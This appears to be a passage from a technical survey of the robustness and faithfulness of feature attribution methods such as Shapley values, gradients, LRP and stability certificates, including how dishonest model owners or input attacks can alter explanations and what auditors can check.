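LIME and KernelSHAP were open to manipulation because they query the model on unrealistic inputs. The remedy there is to make the queries realistic. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, work out how much this helps for methods that score a feature by removing it. A model needs a value in every column, so removal means averaging its output over replacement values:

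$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big].$$

$S$ is the set of columns kept, and $q$ is the distribution that supplies values for the rest, $\bar S$. Baseline removal inserts the same values every time. Marginal removal draws values from other records, regardless of the values in $S$. Conditional removal draws only values that are plausible given those in $S$, so the completed record stays on the data distribution.

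The woman in the loan example has an income of 0.5 and a tax of 0.2. Marginal removal might replace her tax with another applicant's tax of 0.1, which raises the manipulated model's score from −0.85 to 99.15. Conditional removal can only replace it with 0.2, so the score stays at −0.85, as in the original model.

For Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores that KernelSHAP estimates, Lin and colleagues prove that two models $f$ and $\tilde f$ have attributions $\phi$ satisfying

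$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(\tilde f,x)\| \le 2\sqrt{m}\;\max_{x'}\,|f(x') - \tilde f(x')|,$$

where $m$ is the number of features. With baseline or marginal removal, the maximum runs over all possible inputs. With conditional removal, it runs only over inputs that the data distribution can produce. The bank's two models agree on all of those, so their conditional attributions must be identical.

Protection against changes to the input goes the other way. For conditional removal the bound is

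$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\| \le 2\sqrt{m}\,(L + 2BM)\,\|x - x'\|,$$

and for the other two kinds $L + 2BM$ shrinks to $L$. Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change, $B$ is the largest size of the output, and $M$ measures how quickly the plausible replacements change when the kept columns change. If the columns are independent, $M$ is zero and conditional removal loses nothing.

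For normally distributed data in which two standardised columns have correlation $\rho$ and the others are independent, the formula that Lin and colleagues derive gives

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

This is 0.58 for a correlation of 0.5, 1.5 for 0.9 and 5.0 for 0.99, and it grows without bound as $\rho$ approaches 1. The closer the data lie to a thin surface, the more freedom a dishonest owner has. Conditional removal then becomes more valuable, but its guarantee against input changes becomes weaker.

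Lin and colleagues tested both effects with logistic regression on four columns, two of them identical. Switching the weights from (5, 0, 3, 1) to (0, 5, 3, 1) does not change the model's predictions on such data. The Shapley values hardly moved under conditional removal, but they could change a great deal under baseline and marginal removal. When the inputs changed instead, the largest shifts in the attributions occurred under conditional removal. These shifts were finite, while the theorem's bound for identical columns is infinite, so the theorem overstates the danger. However, the input changes were random, and an attacker could find worse ones.

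The theorems assume exact conditional distributions, which are about as hard to obtain as an exact tangent space. On a dataset of wines, Lin and colleagues had to train a generative model to supply the replacements, and an owner could exploit any unrealistic values that such a model produces. On images they used only baseline removal, as is common practice, because the alternatives take more computation. Lowering $L$ with weight decay is easier, and it made Shapley values more stable under random input changes for all three kinds of removal on the wine data.

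### Training gradients towards the manifold

Bordt and colleagues measure a gradient's alignment by the fraction of its length that lies in the tangent space:

$$\frac{\|P\,\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

If the tangent space has $k$ dimensions, a random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/D}$, so evidence of alignment requires a higher score than that. The gradient exceeded this baseline on all six of their datasets, though not always by much. For the CIFAR-10 images in their user study, the gradient averaged 0.27, against a baseline of $\sqrt{144/3072} \approx 0.22$, and input times gradient reached 0.43. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were also better aligned than the plain gradient on every dataset.

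High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network's gradients align with the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues constructed a problem where a network makes no test errors but has badly misaligned gradients, and proved that such problems exist for every input dimension above one. Ensuring alignment requires changing the training or the architecture.

Adversarial training improved the gradient's alignment with the manifold on every dataset where it was tried. On the generated digits, the fraction of the gradient's length that lay along the manifold rose from 0.31 to 0.68. In terms of squared length, the off-manifold share fell from 90% to 54%, still more than half.

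It is odd that this works at all, because adversarial training treats every direction in pixel space alike. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on two definitions. Let $u$ be random noise and $u_{\text{off}} = (I-P)u$ its off-manifold part. A model is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho_1$, and has aligned gradients to degree $\rho_2$, if

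$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho_1, \qquad \frac{\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2.$$

For small noise, the two ratios are equal. To first order, the noise $u$ changes the output by $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$. If $u$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the average square of this change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. For the off-manifold part of the noise, it is $\sigma^2\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Dividing the off-manifold average by the full one cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the second ratio. If the gradient has a component of length 3 along the manifold and one of length 4 off it, both ratios are 16/25, or 0.64.

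A network therefore acquires aligned gradients if it learns to ignore off-manifold noise. Consider a penalty on the size of the gradient, a relative of adversarial training, which splits into two parts:

$$\ell + \lambda\|P\,\nabla f\|^2 + \lambda\|(I-P)\,\nabla f\|^2.$$

The network needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing the middle term eventually increases the loss $\ell$. Reducing the last term does not lower accuracy, and training can reduce it first. Srinivas and colleagues argue for this but do not prove it.

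The argument is exact for the bank's formula. The projected explanation, (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), is the smallest weight vector that gives real applicants the same scores. A penalty on the weights would remove the manipulation, but the bank decides whether to apply one. Robust training can protect an honest owner's explanations against outsiders who alter inputs, but it doesn't help an auditor facing a dishonest owner.

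An earlier account explained the clearer heatmaps of robust networks without a manifold. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest point with another label is

$$\frac{|x\cdot w|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The more robust the classifier is at $x$, the more its gradient must resemble the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, found the same tendency in a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned with gradient penalties of different strengths, although the relation was looser than in linear models. If the data fill a flat subspace through the origin, $|\cos\theta|$ cannot exceed the fraction that Bordt and colleagues measure, so resembling the image implies some alignment with the manifold. On a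 curved manifold it need not.

### Three regimes of robust training

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, from very weak to very strong, and estimated the tangent space with a 128-dimensional autoencoder. They also used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare each gradient with a diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more probable. All the methods produced the same sequence.

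| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity to the diffusion model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | higher than along it | about normal | high | low |
| Bayes-aligned | lower than along it | about normal | high | highest |
| Excessive | low | falling | falls steeply | declining |

The middle regime takes its name from the Bayes optimal classifier, the best one possible given perfect knowledge of the data. On ImageNet, the similarity also rose with robustness. It fell again only in the very robust networks that Srinivas and colleagues trained on a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. More robust training therefore does not always improve explanations, because past a certain point the gradient along the manifold shrinks too, and the network loses the ability to classify.

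A network can enter the middle regime while over nine tenths of its squared gradient is still off the manifold, so the regime requires less alignment than its name suggests. The CIFAR-10 experiment compares steps of a fixed size along and off the manifold, whereas the definition uses noise spread over all directions. A network whose gradient is unrelated to the manifold responds equally to small steps of equal length along and off the manifold, but its $\rho_2$ is 0.96 because 2,944 of the 3,072 directions are off the manifold.

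Srinivas and colleagues also argue that good gradients lie on a smaller surface than the data manifold, which they call the signal manifold. In a photograph of a dog on grass, changing the grass gives another realistic photograph, so that change runs along the data manifold. If the grass is equally likely behind cats and dogs, it carries no information about the label. The gradient of the Bayes optimal classifier is

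$$\nabla\log p(y{=}i\mid x) = \nabla\log p(x\mid y{=}i) - \sum_j p(y{=}j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y{=}j).$$

The part that concerns the grass is the same for every class, and the probabilities in the sum add up to 1, so this part cancels and only the part that concerns the animal remains. In a test with digits next to an irrelevant letter A, an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive than an ordinary network to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit.

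A real classifier may rely on the grass. Projecting its gradient onto the data manifold would keep the part that reflects this reliance, as an auditor would want, because the data determine how the model responds to grass. Projecting onto the signal manifold would remove that part and hide the model's mistake.

### Aligned gradients can still be unstable

Neither Bordt and colleagues nor Srinivas and colleagues attacked an explanation in these studies, and alignment does not show whether an explanation would withstand an attack. For $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with a third component that is zero in all the data, the gradient always lies in the plane of the data, so its alignment is perfect, but a small step can still move all the attribution from one component to the other. Conversely, the bank's manipulated weights are poorly aligned, with less than a thousandth of their length along the manifold,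 but no change to an application can alter them.

In the attack experiments, adversarial training made explanations only slightly more stable on CIFAR-10 but much more stable on Imagenette. Dombrowski and colleagues stabilised explanations by reducing curvature, without reference to a manifold. Measuring both gradient alignment with the manifold and stability under attack on the same networks would show how often the two occur together.

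### Projection at a hidden layer

The same projection is possible inside the network. If $t$ is a direction along the data manifold at $x$, then $J_\varphi t$ is a direction along the surface of hidden activations. An auditor who has estimated the tangent space for images can therefore use $J_\varphi$ to calculate the tangent space for activations, and project the hidden units' gradient $\nabla h$ onto it.

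In theory, projecting gradients onto the manifold would undo some of the manipulations that hidden units allow. In the earlier example, the owner duplicates a unit and gives the copies outgoing weights of 100 and −99. The copies always have equal activations, so their activations can only vary along (1, 1). Projecting (100, −99) onto that direction gives (0.5, 0.5), which splits the original unit's weight of 1 equally between them. The extra channel that Viering and colleagues held at 100 for every image never varies, so its projected gradient is zero and Grad-CAM would ignore it. Projection would not undo rescaling, because a unit that varies independently of the others keeps its inflated gradient.

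Nobody appears to have tested hidden-layer projection against attacks on explanations, though researchers have used similar ideas for other purposes. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers language models by changing their activations. Moving the activations in a straight line tended to produce unintended predictions, while following the curve on which the activations lie kept the predictions closer to the target. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) applies a projection at the output layer of networks that predict an angle. The network outputs a point in the plane, and only movement around the circle changes the answer, so the method discards the part of the output gradient that points away from the centre. This made almost no difference on a standard test that deletes the highest-scoring pixels, with a score of 6.166 compared with 6.164 for the best version of ordinary Integrated Gradients.

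The nearest equivalent in a hidden layer is the learning algorithm in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, which trains networks without backpropagation by adding noise to a layer and correlating it with changes in the output. If $g$ is the true gradient at that layer and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, the method recovers $\Sigma g$ on average. The noise is confined to the main directions in which the activations vary, so $\Sigma$ is proportional to the projection $P$ onto those directions, and the network learns from $Pg$. On CIFAR-10 the method came close to the accuracy of backpropagation, so the projected gradient kept most of what the network needed to learn.

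An explanation might lose more, because in the same experiments, capturing the gradients took substantially more principal components than capturing the activations. Directions in which the activations hardly vary still accounted for much of the gradient. Mackey and colleagues also found useful information off the manifold in the hidden layers of language models. An auditor who kept only the main directions of the activations would discard some of the network's real computation along with whatever an adversary had added.

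## Whether a stable attribution is a correct one

A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score stays the same under every attack, but it contains no information about the prediction. The constant channel that Viering and colleagues added to VGG-16 produced such a map. Stability alone is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network does with the input.

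A faithful explanation can also be unstable. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, a tiny change in the input can move all the credit from one component to the other, and the gradient is correct before and after. Giving each component a score of 0.5 at both points would be more stable but would not describe the function at either point. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) generalises this to any model that behaves discontinuously, where a locally faithful explanation cannot also be stable under small perturbations. Some researchers therefore argue that much of the measured fragility comes from the network or the measure of change rather than the attribution method.

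*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. Without robustness, several conflicting explanations of the same behaviour can coexist. That is a good reason to want stability, but faithfulness still needs its own test, because a constant map is stable whether or not it is faithful.

Tests of faithfulness can also disagree. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the highlighted components remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those components are removed, so higher is better. Suppose a classifier gives a three-word text a score of 1. Word A alone scores 0.6 and word B alone scores 0.3, while A with C scores 0.6 and B with C scores 0.9. Sufficiency favours highlighting A, because the score falls to 0.6 with A alone but to 0.3 with B alone. Comprehensiveness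 favours B, because the score falls to 0.6 without B but only to 0.9 without A. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that the choice of test is not neutral.

### Maps that ignore the later layers

One popular LRP rule, the $z^+$ rule, passes on only positive contributions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that the resulting maps hardly depend on the network's later layers. On VGG-16, the maps of the same photograph for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Randomising the last layer's weights changed the outputs but left the maps nearly the same, apart from an occasional sign reversal.

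At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix $Z^+$ that has no negative entries:

$$r_{\text{pixels}} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_{\text{output}}.$$

Each multiplication blends the scores. Suppose every layer has two units and the matrix

$$Z^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If all the relevance starts on the first unit, (1, 0) becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.5002, 0.4998) after five. Starting from (0, 1) gives (0.4998, 0.5002) after five layers, so the pixels receive almost the same map whichever unit the upper layers relied on. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix that turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map.

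Sixt and colleagues measured this in real networks by replacing the relevance at a late layer with pairs of random vectors and passing both back through the network. For nearly all the modified rules they tested, the two results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Even in a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, the median similarity for the $z^+$ rule was above 0.999999. DeepLIFT did not converge, because it lets positive and negative relevance mix, but it did once they removed that mixing. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and the basic LRP rule that reduces to input times gradient do not have this problem.

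This affects the layer comparison by Carbone and colleagues, because one of their three LRP rules passed on only positive contributions. Under that rule, heatmaps that start at the middle layer and at the output can look alike, and therefore be equally stable, whatever the layers in between compute. Their networks for the digit and clothing images had only three layers of weights, so the convergence may have been incomplete. The advantage of Bayesian networks also appeared with the epsilon rule, so convergence cannot explain all of it.

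Maps that ignore the later layers are still vulnerable to input attacks, because the entries of $Z^+$ depend on the activations, which an attacker can change. Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated LRP maps whose rules do not reduce to a gradient. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favorably, as representations of the input information that the network used rather than as scores for the inputs. Even then, a map that is the same for the cat and the spaniel cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

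### Requiring similar outputs as well as similar inputs

Most stability tests treat two images as similar if their pixel values are close. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the network may not treat them as similar. If the network's output changes, an explanation that changes with it may be correct. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

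They therefore count $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \le \rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the score of the predicted class before softmax. Their metric, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average change in the attribution $A$ over such inputs:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|A(x) - A(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

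A lower value means a more stable explanation.

To produce similar inputs, they train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. They train a separate generator for each image, using about 1,500 copies of that image as the "real" data. Further loss terms control the class score and preserve the label. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

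Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained networks with networks trained for only one or two epochs, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. A standard sensitivity measure, which compares nearby training images with the same predicted label, ranked the attribution methods differently on the two kinds of network. Integrated Gradients went from last place on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network to fourth on the briefly trained one, and guided backpropagation went from third place to last on the X-rays. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks every time.

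However, the order of the methods can be consistent without being correct. The formula does not rescale the attributions, so dividing all of a method's scores by ten would make it look ten times as stable. Differences in scale between methods could therefore keep the order the same. The tolerance, $\delta$, is also loose. It is 5 in the examples shown, and a fall of 5 in the predicted class's score lowers a confidence of 99.9% to 87% if the other class scores do not change. As printed, the loss term pushes the score to fall by at least $\delta$, which is the opposite of what the definition requires, although the images reported stayed within the limit.

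Attacks that hold the network's outputs fixed are a harder test of this argument. Dombrowski and colleagues' attack did this and still replaced whole heatmaps. But a network can produce the same output for different reasons. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ equals 2 at both $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, but it depends on $x_1$ at the first point and $x_2$ at the second. Holding the outputs fixed therefore rules out a changed output as the explanation for a changed attribution, but leaves open whether the network or the method is unstable.

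Kiourti and colleagues measured faithfulness separately from stability by replacing random sets of pixels with baseline values and correlating the fall in the class score with each set's total attribution. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest correlation. The less stable Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had higher correlations. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. However, the test may favour those two methods because their scores estimate a change from a baseline, whereas SmoothGrad's scores are rates of change.

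### Counting a small shift as a large change

Top-k overlap can exaggerate how far a heatmap moved. If the three highest-scoring pixels in a row are 2, 4 and 6 before an attack and 3, 5 and 7 after it, the overlap is zero, although a person would see almost the same map. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, therefore accept near misses. With $S$ and $T$ as the top $k$ pixels before and after the attack, they compute

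$$\frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k},$$

where $N_w(S)$ contains every pixel within $w$ positions of a pixel in $S$, including diagonally. In the example, $w = 1$ raises the score from 0 to 1.

The correction raises the measured overlap substantially. On MNIST, the overlap for Integrated Gradients after Ghorbani and colleagues' top-$k$ attack was about 40% without the correction and more than 90% with a tolerance of one pixel ($w = 1$). One flower photograph scored 0.14 on plain overlap and 0.62 with $w = 2$. Kamath and colleagues also tried selecting the top pixels one at a time and excluding the neighbours of each chosen pixel, which spreads the selection over the whole object. Combined with $w = 2$, this raised the flower's score as high as 0.95.

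Some of the increase is due to chance. The 3 × 3 neighbourhoods of 100 pixels scattered at random over a 28 × 28 image would cover about two thirds of it, so two unrelated selections would score about 0.67 with $w = 1$, against 0.13 for plain overlap. Corrected for chance, the MNIST figures become roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The gap is still wide, but the 0.7 is no longer evidence that the attack did almost nothing. Real attributions cluster more than random pixels, which lowers the chance level, while choosing spread-out pixels raises it.

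The original measure has the same problem under random noise. The table gives average overlaps on ImageNet after Kamath and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value.

| Method | Ordinary ResNet-50, plain overlap | Ordinary, within 3 pixels | Adversarially trained, plain overlap | Adversarially trained, within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
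| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

An overlap of 0.26 after an attack is weak evidence on its own, since noise can lower the overlap as much. Adversarial training stabilised explanations on smaller datasets, but here it clearly helped only DeepLIFT.

A survey of human judgments offers weaker support for the new measure. Kamath and colleagues report that 70% of responses agreed with it and 30% with plain overlap. But they counted a response as agreeing with the new measure if the person saw no difference between the maps, found both relevant despite a difference, or preferred the altered map. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreeing with plain overlap.

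Whether a small shift in an attribution matters depends on the use. A shift of two pixels in a medical image will not change where a biopsy is taken, but a shift from "income" to the neighbouring column "gender" in a loan model changes the meaning of the explanation. Neither table columns nor hidden channels have meaningful neighbours, so a comparison between pixels and channels cannot include a tolerance for small shifts. Still, the biopsy example suggests that plain overlap makes fine pixel maps look worse than coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, in which a two-pixel shift usually stays within one cell.

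### Gradients that miss the evidence

Users of gradient heatmaps assume that pixels with large gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with small ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption by retraining. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top $k$ percent of pixels and the other with only the bottom $k$ percent. The remaining pixels became zero. They then trained a fresh network on each dataset and subtracted the test accuracies:

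$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for recognising the object than those with the largest. Standard fully connected networks did better on photographs of house numbers, but on Fashion MNIST their gradients were mostly no better than a random ranking. Adversarially trained networks had positive differences on all four datasets, and training against larger perturbations increased them.

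Retraining measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The outline of the blacked-out area can also reveal the label. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other holds a meaningless square pattern. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blacking out the pattern changed almost no predictions, so they relied on the digit.

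The standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit block and the other block, while adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the standard networks' gradients highlighted it correctly. They conclude that the gradient for one image can highlight places where the evidence appears in other images, and they call this feature leakage.

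A smaller version shows how this happens. Suppose an input has ten positions, and one of the first five holds +1 or −1, which is also the label. All the others hold zero. The function $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is always

$$(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).$$

No input attack can change this explanation, but it never shows which position decided the case. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can also have equally large gradients at every position that carries evidence in at least one input, even though such a network could respond differently to each input. In their experiments, a standard network's gradients showed this pattern, while an adversarially trained network's gradients highlighted the right position.

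The gradient here is accurate as a slope, because the output would respond if evidence appeared in another position, but it is a mistake to read it as a list of the evidence in this input. Input times gradient gives the right answer in the small example because the other positions hold zero. That reason does not apply to BlockMNIST, where the meaningless pattern is not blank. Changing the network's training improved the explanation without changing the formula, so stability and correctness need not trade off in the way that SmoothGrad's results suggest.

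### Advice that has to jump

Some explanations are meant to provide recourse, which means helping people change a decision, for instance by telling a rejected applicant what to improve. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution "recourse sensitive" if it points in a direction that would help the person enough, whenever such a direction exists, and "robust" if it is continuous, so that it never jumps between neighbouring inputs.

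Suppose a person can move $x$ by at most 2 and needs $f(x) = x^2$ to rise by at least 1. Only moving left works when $x < -0.75$, only moving right works when $x > 0.75$, and either direction works in between. An attribution whose sign shows which way to move must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though either would work. SmoothGrad assigns the score $2x$, so it fails at $x = 0$.

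The general theorem assumes only that the benefit to the person depends solely on the model's outputs before and after the change, that for some pair of outputs the change benefits the person enough but staying put does not, and that the person can move freely along some line segment longer than the maximum step. Under these assumptions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Not every model has this problem. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, as they do for the bank's linear formula, an attribution that points to the nearest accepted input satisfies both conditions.

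Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a program that accepts profile pictures with enough contrast between person and background. For a picture without any contrast, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all give zero everywhere, although darkening or lightening the background would get it accepted. Two nearly identical pictures might need opposite advice, and a method that gave it would fail a stability test even if the advice was correct for both.

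They suggest explaining the model through abstract features $z = g(x)$ in which it is linear. In the example, $z = x^2$ always has a score of 1, so its attribution is stable. This is weaker support for feature-level attribution than it seems, because the person can change only $x$ and still has to choose between left and right. The jump has moved from the attribution to the translation of $z$ back into $x$. They also suggest reporting all the directions that would help.

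A different impossibility concerns explanations across retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features so closely related that different training runs rank them in different orders. If half the runs rank income above tax and the other half rank tax above income, any fixed order is wrong for half the models. Averaging the scores over many runs is stable but leaves the two features tied. Averages over Bayesian networks have the same problem when hidden units are interchangeable.

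### What stability certificates guarantee

A certificate replaces the search for a successful attack with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee may concern something other than the heatmap. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify the prediction. They first turn the attribution into a mask $\alpha$ that keeps, for example, the top 25% of image patches and blacks out the rest. The stability rate is the probability that the network's prediction from the visible patches stays the same when someone reveals up to $r$ more at random:

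$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha'}\big[\,f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same class}\,\big].$$

Here $x \odot \alpha$ is the masked image, and $\alpha'$ is drawn uniformly from the masks that add at most $r$ patches to $\alpha$. Soft stability means this rate is high, and hard stability requires it to be 1. In one photograph, the patches LIME chose were enough for the network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more changed the prediction to "coral reef".

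The rate is easy to estimate by sampling. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1 - \eta$, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random masks. For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, that is 150 masks, however large the network is. Earlier certificates required a heavily smoothed and less accurate network. On image classifiers, Jin and colleagues found higher rates for LIME and SHAP than for gradient-based methods, though the methods were hard to tell apart on a language model.

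Testing random masks gives little evidence about what an adversary could do by choosing the worst one. With 196 patches and 49 already visible, there are more than half a million ways to reveal up to three more. If 100 of these change the prediction, the stability rate is 99.98%, and 150 samples would probably miss all 100. The sampling certificate for hard stability has the same limitation, because it shows only that harmful additions are rare.

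The rate also does not measure faithfulness. It compares the predictions for two masked images, not the prediction for the original, so patches that make the network predict the wrong animal can score perfectly. A mask that reveals the whole image is perfectly stable because there is nothing left to add. Above all, the certificate applies only to the original image and mask, so an attacker could change the heatmap completely without violating it.

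Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, do give guarantees for the scores themselves. They repeatedly add random noise to the input, compute the explanation each time and estimate a confidence interval for each component's median score. Each sample is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so with ten samples the median lies between the second-lowest and second-highest score 97.9% of the time. Their smoothed maps also helped against attacks, including some designed with knowledge of the defence. But the interval describes typical scores under the chosen noise and does not bound what an attacker can do.

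### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of input-level and feature-level attributions should use the same trained network and the same images. Otherwise the explanations may differ because the networks differ, as could be the case in the tests by Bhalla and colleagues. The comparison should also apply the same formula at both levels and state which layer it uses. If the formula is Integrated Gradients with baseline $x'$, the matching baseline at the hidden layer is $\varphi(x')$. Sarpong and Commey trace many attribution failures to unstated choices such as the baseline and the sampling distribution.

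Attacks on the pixel scores and the channel scores need the same cap on pixel changes, the same number of steps and the same tolerance for changes in the output. Each set of scores also needs its own attack, because reusing images designed to change the pixel scores would favour the channel scores. Random noise of the same size provides a control for both.

The number of scored components should also be the same at the input and the hidden layer. VGG-16 has 150,528 input values but 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. The top 1% is about 1,505 components at the input and five at the hidden layer, where replacing one channel lowers the overlap by 20 percentage points. Using the same percentage at both levels makes the overlap expected by chance equal, but the overlap is still measured less precisely at the hidden layer. Dividing the image into 512 regions and adding up the scores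 in each would allow the same $k$ at both levels.

Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test, both before and after the attack. On the attacked image, the experimenter can remove the components that the old explanation ranked highest, restore them, and then remove those that the new explanation ranks highest. If removing the old components lowers the class score by 1 and removing the new ones lowers it by 4, the network has probably changed what it relies on, and the new explanation correctly reflects that. If the results are reversed, the attack has made the explanation wrong. The replacement values should be realistic for both features and inputs, as in the conditional removal that Lin and colleagues studied. Heo and colleagues ran a similar check, but on only one fooled network.
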